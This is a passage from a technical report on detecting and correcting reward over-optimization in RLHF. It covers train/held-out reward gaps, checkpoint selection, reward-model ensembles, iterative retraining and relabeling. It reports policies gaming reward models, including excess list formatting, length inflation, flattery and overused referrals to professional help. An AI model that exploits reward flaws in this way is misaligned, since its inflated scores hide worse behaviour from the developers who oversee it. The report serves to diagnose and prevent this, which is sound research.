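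A score's position within the range shows where the reward model has data, and only indirectly whether the responses are good. The policies' behaviour is stronger evidence, because their habit of recommending professional help (described in the previous section) made them much less useful.

An average over all the prompts would have hidden this, and neither stopping earlier nor training longer would have fixed both problems. Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by including more requests for help in the reinforcement learning prompts. A developer can find such cases by running both tests from the start of this section separately on each kind of request, although this requires several hundred prompts of each kind.

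### Policies that narrow their range of responses

Reinforcement learning usually makes a policy's responses less varied. One way to measure this is to compare the success rate for a single attempt with the share of problems that the policy solves at least once in many attempts. Training can raise the first number while lowering the second. Suppose the initial policy solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average success rate for a single attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the initial policy almost certainly solves both, while the trained policy solves only one.

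*The Best of N Worlds* (2025) describes this trade-off as typical. It was also the most common result for Cheng and colleagues, especially in mathematics, but they found exceptions. On BoxNet, a planning task that the initial Qwen model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with a single attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. On a set of programming contests, adding 5,000 coding problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change in success rate with 1,024 attempts.

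They also used a language model to sort 16 responses per question by solution method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. About 13% of the trained model's responses used a method that did not appear in the initial model's 16 responses to the same question. These methods may not have been new, because a method that the initial model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses.

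Under this report's definitions, narrowing is neither overfitting nor underfitting in itself. The reward depends on the quality of each response, so without a penalty, the policy that maximises it writes only its highest-scoring responses. If the gains hold on new prompts and under other judges, the policy isn't overfit. Losing other ways of reaching a correct answer does no harm when the user wants only that answer.

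Narrowing can lead to underfitting, though. Once the success rate on the second problem falls from 1% to zero, every attempt in every group fails and the policy can no longer learn from that problem, even though training might have raised the rate to 90%. In Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' unsuccessful runs, for example, the probability of switching tools shrank. Narrowing is also a drawback when a product selects from many attempts, users want a range of ideas, or the developer needs varied responses for new comparisons. Bai and colleagues partly addressed the need for varied responses by collecting data from several checkpoints at once.

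Entropy alone is a poor guide to whether narrowing has harmed a model. Khatri and colleagues compared two runs with different batch sizes. Entropy fell almost identically in both, but the run with larger batches did much better on other tests.

Success over many attempts can mislead as well. Answers to the AIME contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. A policy that has stopped guessing may therefore seem to have lost an ability it never had. Someone has to check the reasoning behind the rare successes to see whether they were guesses. It also helps to measure success over many attempts on both training and new problems. A fall on new problems alone would suggest overfitting. If success falls on the training problems too, the policy may be losing rare solutions before it can learn from them.

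## Deciding when to stop and what to change

A developer who has measured the three gaps at several checkpoints must decide which checkpoint to keep and what to change before the next run. Changes in the gaps between checkpoints are a better guide than their size, because a policy with wide gaps may still be improving.

| Change since the last checkpoint | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
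| Prompt gap widens, I₂ stops rising | The policy is memorising answers to its training prompts | More prompts, or fewer passes over them |
| Reward-sample gap widens, I₃ stops rising | The policy is exploiting accidents in the first reward model's comparisons | An earlier checkpoint now; more comparisons or a larger reward model next time |
| Shared-error gap widens, I₄ stops rising | Raters have a bias, or the responses are unlike any they compared | Different labels |
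| Gaps widen, I₄ keeps rising | The scores exaggerate a real improvement | More training, with frequent human checks |
| Gaps stay small, I₃ and I₄ rise | The policy is underfit | More training, or a weaker KL penalty |
| Nothing changes | The run is finished, stuck or broken | The fault checks in the previous section |

If none of the gaps shrinks during a run, the four measures peak in a fixed order. I₄ equals I₃ minus the shared-error gap, so once I₃ starts to fall, I₄ must fall too. People's judgment (I₄) therefore peaks no later than the second reward model's score (I₃). By the same argument, that score peaks no later than the training reward model's score on new prompts, which peaks no later than its score on the training prompts. A developer who can collect only a few human judgments should treat the peak of I₃ as the latest reasonable stopping point, since the best checkpoint may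 come well before it.

### One run with five checkpoints

The win rates below are invented. The developer scored 2,000 prompts for each of the first three measures and collected 500 human judgments per checkpoint. Checkpoint 4 has the same results as the policy in the second section.

| Checkpoint | Training prompts, first reward model (±2) | New prompts, first reward model (±2) | New prompts, second reward model (±2) | New prompts, people (±4) |
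|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 62% | 60% | 58% |
| 2 | 70% | 68% | 65% | 63% |
| 3 | 77% | 74% | 69% | **66%** |
| 4 | 84% | 80% | **71%** | 62% |
| 5 | **90%** | 83% | 68% | 56% |

The training reward peaks at checkpoint 5, the second reward model's score at checkpoint 4, and the human win rate at checkpoint 3. Checkpoint 5 is easy to rule out because its human win rate is 10 points lower than checkpoint 3's and the second reward model's score has also started to fall.

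The choice between checkpoints 3 and 4 is closer. The second reward model's score rises by 2 points. Some of the noise cancels because both checkpoints answered the same prompts, but even if their results have a correlation of 0.5, the margin on the difference is 2.2 points. The 4-point drop in the human win rate is also within its margin, so the developer should have people compare the two checkpoints directly. If they prefer checkpoint 3 in 54% of 1,050 comparisons, with a margin of 3 points, that is enough to choose it. An even split would also favour checkpoint 3, because it would offer the same quality while relying less on scores that don't reflect people's preferences.

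Checkpoint 2 has even smaller gaps, but stopping there would give up a 4-point gain under the second reward model, and the human judgments also favor checkpoint 3. Because the developer picked checkpoint 3 partly for its high human score, that score of 66% is probably slightly too high, and the reported figure should come from the final prompts.

The same table can help decide what to change. Between checkpoints 3 and 4, the training win rate rises by 7 points and the human win rate falls by 4, so the total shortfall grows by 11. The prompt gap accounts for 1 of those points, the reward-sample gap for 4 and the shared-error gap for 6. The last two figures are too close to rank with confidence, but adding prompts would probably help least. Having new raters compare checkpoint 4's responses could reduce both of the larger gaps.

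### Stopping early and limiting KL

Stopping early can keep all three gaps small, but only by giving up further optimization, so it can't raise the peak. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acts like early stopping, and to the extent that it does, it can't raise the peak either.

Automatic stopping rules need a score that the policy isn't training on. *EvalStop* (2026) proposes that platforms running many training jobs stop a job when its scores on downstream evaluations show over-optimization. In simulation, 98% of the runs it stopped were over-optimizing, and it stopped only 1.5% of the healthy ones. The simpler alternatives were to stop at a fixed point in the run or when the loss levelled off. One of these stopped far too many healthy runs, and the other missed about half of the over-optimizing ones. The method has not been tested on real training runs, where evaluation scores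 may be noisier.

After a disappointing release, Meta limited how often its reward model should prefer a new version of a chat model to the previous one. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's social chat characters. On prompts from real users, the reward model preferred version 12 to its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal testing, it preferred version 12 only 43.7% of the time. In a seven-day test with users, the number of people engaging hardly changed, and engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Meta now keeps the reward model's win rate below 65% and aims for 60%. Engagement rose again with the next three versions.

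The 65% limit rests on one failure and depends on that reward model's calibration, so other developers shouldn't copy the number. Comparing win rates on two sources of prompts is easier to copy. The 43.7% win rate on internal prompts means the training reward model itself rated the new version as worse, and this warning required neither a second reward model nor new raters. Engagement is also an imperfect measure of quality, as ChatGPT's flattery showed.

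### Ensembles and conservative scoring

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the scores. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores. For example, five reward models might give response 1 scores of 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1 and 3.4, and all give response 2 a score of 1.4.

| Rule | Response 1 | Response 2 |
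|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Worst case: the lowest score | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Uncertainty-weighted: mean − 0.5 × variance | 1.04 | 1.4 |

A mistake by one reward model is enough to put response 1 ahead under the mean. The other two rules are conservative, meaning they lower a response's score when the reward models disagree.

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of raters and reversed 25% of its labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, the mean still led to over-optimization, but the conservative rules did not. The final gold score was up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model, though this percentage is hard to interpret because the score's zero point is arbitrary. With PPO, the conservative rules reduced over-optimization, and adding a small KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it. A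 single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score.

The five reward models learned from the same comparisons and differed only in their random seeds. An ensemble like this can remove errors that vary with the seed, which make up part of the reward-sample gap, but not errors from chance patterns in the sample that every model learns. Training each model on separate comparisons would address those shared errors but leave each model with less data.

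The simulated raters also had no consistent bias, so this experiment couldn't show how ensembles handle the shared-error gap. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences. They pretrained a language model five times with different seeds, then made five reward models from each copy. When reward models chose among candidate summaries, their choices beat the initial policy's summaries at these rates:

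| Reward used to choose | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with different pretraining | 90.0% |

The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so these rates may be too high. In reinforcement learning, a judge not trained on those preferences detected more cases of declining quality.

No ensemble prevented the flaws that its members shared. The share of chatbot answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for overall quality. When it was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and lost numerical details. A conservative rule can't prevent such flaws, because it lowers a score only when the reward models disagree.

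In these results, reward models with the same pretraining overrated each other's choices. If the two reward models in the split-half test share a pretrained model, the reward-sample gap will therefore look too small. If possible, the developer should build the second on a different pretrained model, so that some errors that would otherwise count in the shared-error gap show up in the reward-sample gap.

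Each reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so the lowest of five scores, which a conservative rule uses, is meaningless unless the zero points match. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

Later work has mostly confirmed these limits. Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The plain average picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge typically did. No other rule, including the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted ones, reliably beat the plain average.

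*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trains a policy on other models' evaluations of its answers. Using several evaluators made training smoother, but it still collapsed late in the run, when accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble of reward models grows, the policy approaches the best policy for their average reward, which includes any bias they share.

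*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes replacing the ensemble with one reward model that predicts a distribution of rewards. If that distribution is normal, a standard way of guarding against errors in it gives the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which is the same as the uncertainty-weighted rule. Using one model could save computation, but biased labels would still shift the whole distribution.

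Whichever rule developers choose, they should keep the second reward model out of the ensemble so that it remains an independent test.

### Retraining the reward model between rounds

Another remedy is to collect comparisons of the trained policy's responses, retrain the reward model and optimize again. Wolf and colleagues ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, small reward models and a gold reward model as the rater. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts. In the first round, the gold score became negative beyond about 200 nats of KL divergence. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL. Most methods gained little after the third round, and slight over-optimization remained after the fourth.

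Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. But a reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 prompts also did much better than the first round's without using more data, so part of the benefit came from comparing responses like those the policy now writes. Averaging the scores of reward models from different rounds did no better than using the latest model.

Restarting each round from the initial policy was safest. When training continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of earlier policies helped on average but didn't fix the most over-optimized runs. These results are another reason to keep early checkpoints.

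Retraining on more comparisons can narrow the reward-sample gap and the part of the shared-error gap that comes from responses unlike those in either reward model's training data. It can't correct a bias that raters show in every round. To keep measuring the gaps, the developer has to split each round's comparisons between the two reward models, or the second will have less training data on the new responses than the first.

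Retraining can also go wrong, because the policy determines which responses the raters see. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that a policy can exploit a flaw in the reward model and produce data that reinforces it. In the paper's simulation, the policy first approached the best solution and then drifted away. This was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent true quality, and a larger one helped substantially. The reward model's size, together with the simulation's use of only the most recent data, may explain why Wolf and colleagues saw steady improvement instead.

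Their remedy uses the most recent change in each response's score. If retraining has just lowered the score, the reward model had probably overrated the response, so the method lowers the score further. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy, the method won 242 comparisons with standard retraining, lost 201 and tied 374. A version with access to the true preferences won 440 and lost 256, but a developer wouldn't have that information. The test trained only the reward model's final layer, which may have made the problem worse than usual.

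### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model without new labels. They give more weight to old comparisons whose responses the current policy π is likely to write:

weight = [π(w) / π₀(w)] × [π(l) / π₀(l)]

where w is the response that the rater picked and l is the other one. If π is twice as likely as the initial policy to write w and three times as likely to write l, the pair counts six times. The policy then trains against the new reward model, with a KL penalty measured from its current position instead of from the initial policy.

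For a 1-billion-parameter policy that summarised Reddit posts, the win rate against reference summaries, measured by a gold reward model, rose from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6% after three stages. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the labels and the final judgments, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

The weights may contribute little to the improvement. In a comparison with one run per method, ordinary PPO scored 59.6%, moving only the KL reference point raised this to 67.5%, and the full three-stage method reached 71.7%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came without reweighting. Ackermann and colleagues also flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, so a pair that should count a million times as much as another counts only about 1.4% more. Some of the remaining gain may come from replacing the reward model that the policy had learned to exploit. Retraining with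 equal weights would test this.

In principle, reweighting can reduce the part of the shared-error gap that arises because a reward model fits the initial policy's responses better than the current policy's. Reweighting adds no information, so it can't correct biased labels, and it may widen the reward-sample gap. For example, if 10% of the pairs get a weight of 9.1 and the rest get 0.1, 100,000 comparisons are only about as informative as 12,000 equally weighted ones. Reweighting also requires the probability that the initial policy assigned to each response, so it can't use comparisons of responses from unknown models.

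### Changing the labels

When raters share a bias, the developer has to change what the raters judge or how they judge it, for example by asking them to open the links in a response before choosing.

Nie and colleagues filter out some pairs in which the responses differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model has less chance to learn those shortcuts. They also track which stylistic features are more common in preferred than in rejected responses, and whether those features become more common after each stage of training. Their annotators flag phrases that recur across conversations, which single comparisons can miss. These measures work only for features someone has thought to look for.

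Developers can check real outcomes without identifying the bias in advance. In Wang's arithmetic experiment, checking 5% of the responses was enough to correct an exploitable reward. Where such checks are possible, they can address both the reward-sample and shared-error gaps, because they correct the score whatever caused the error. They don't address the prompt gap, because a policy can memorise correct answers as easily as wrong ones.
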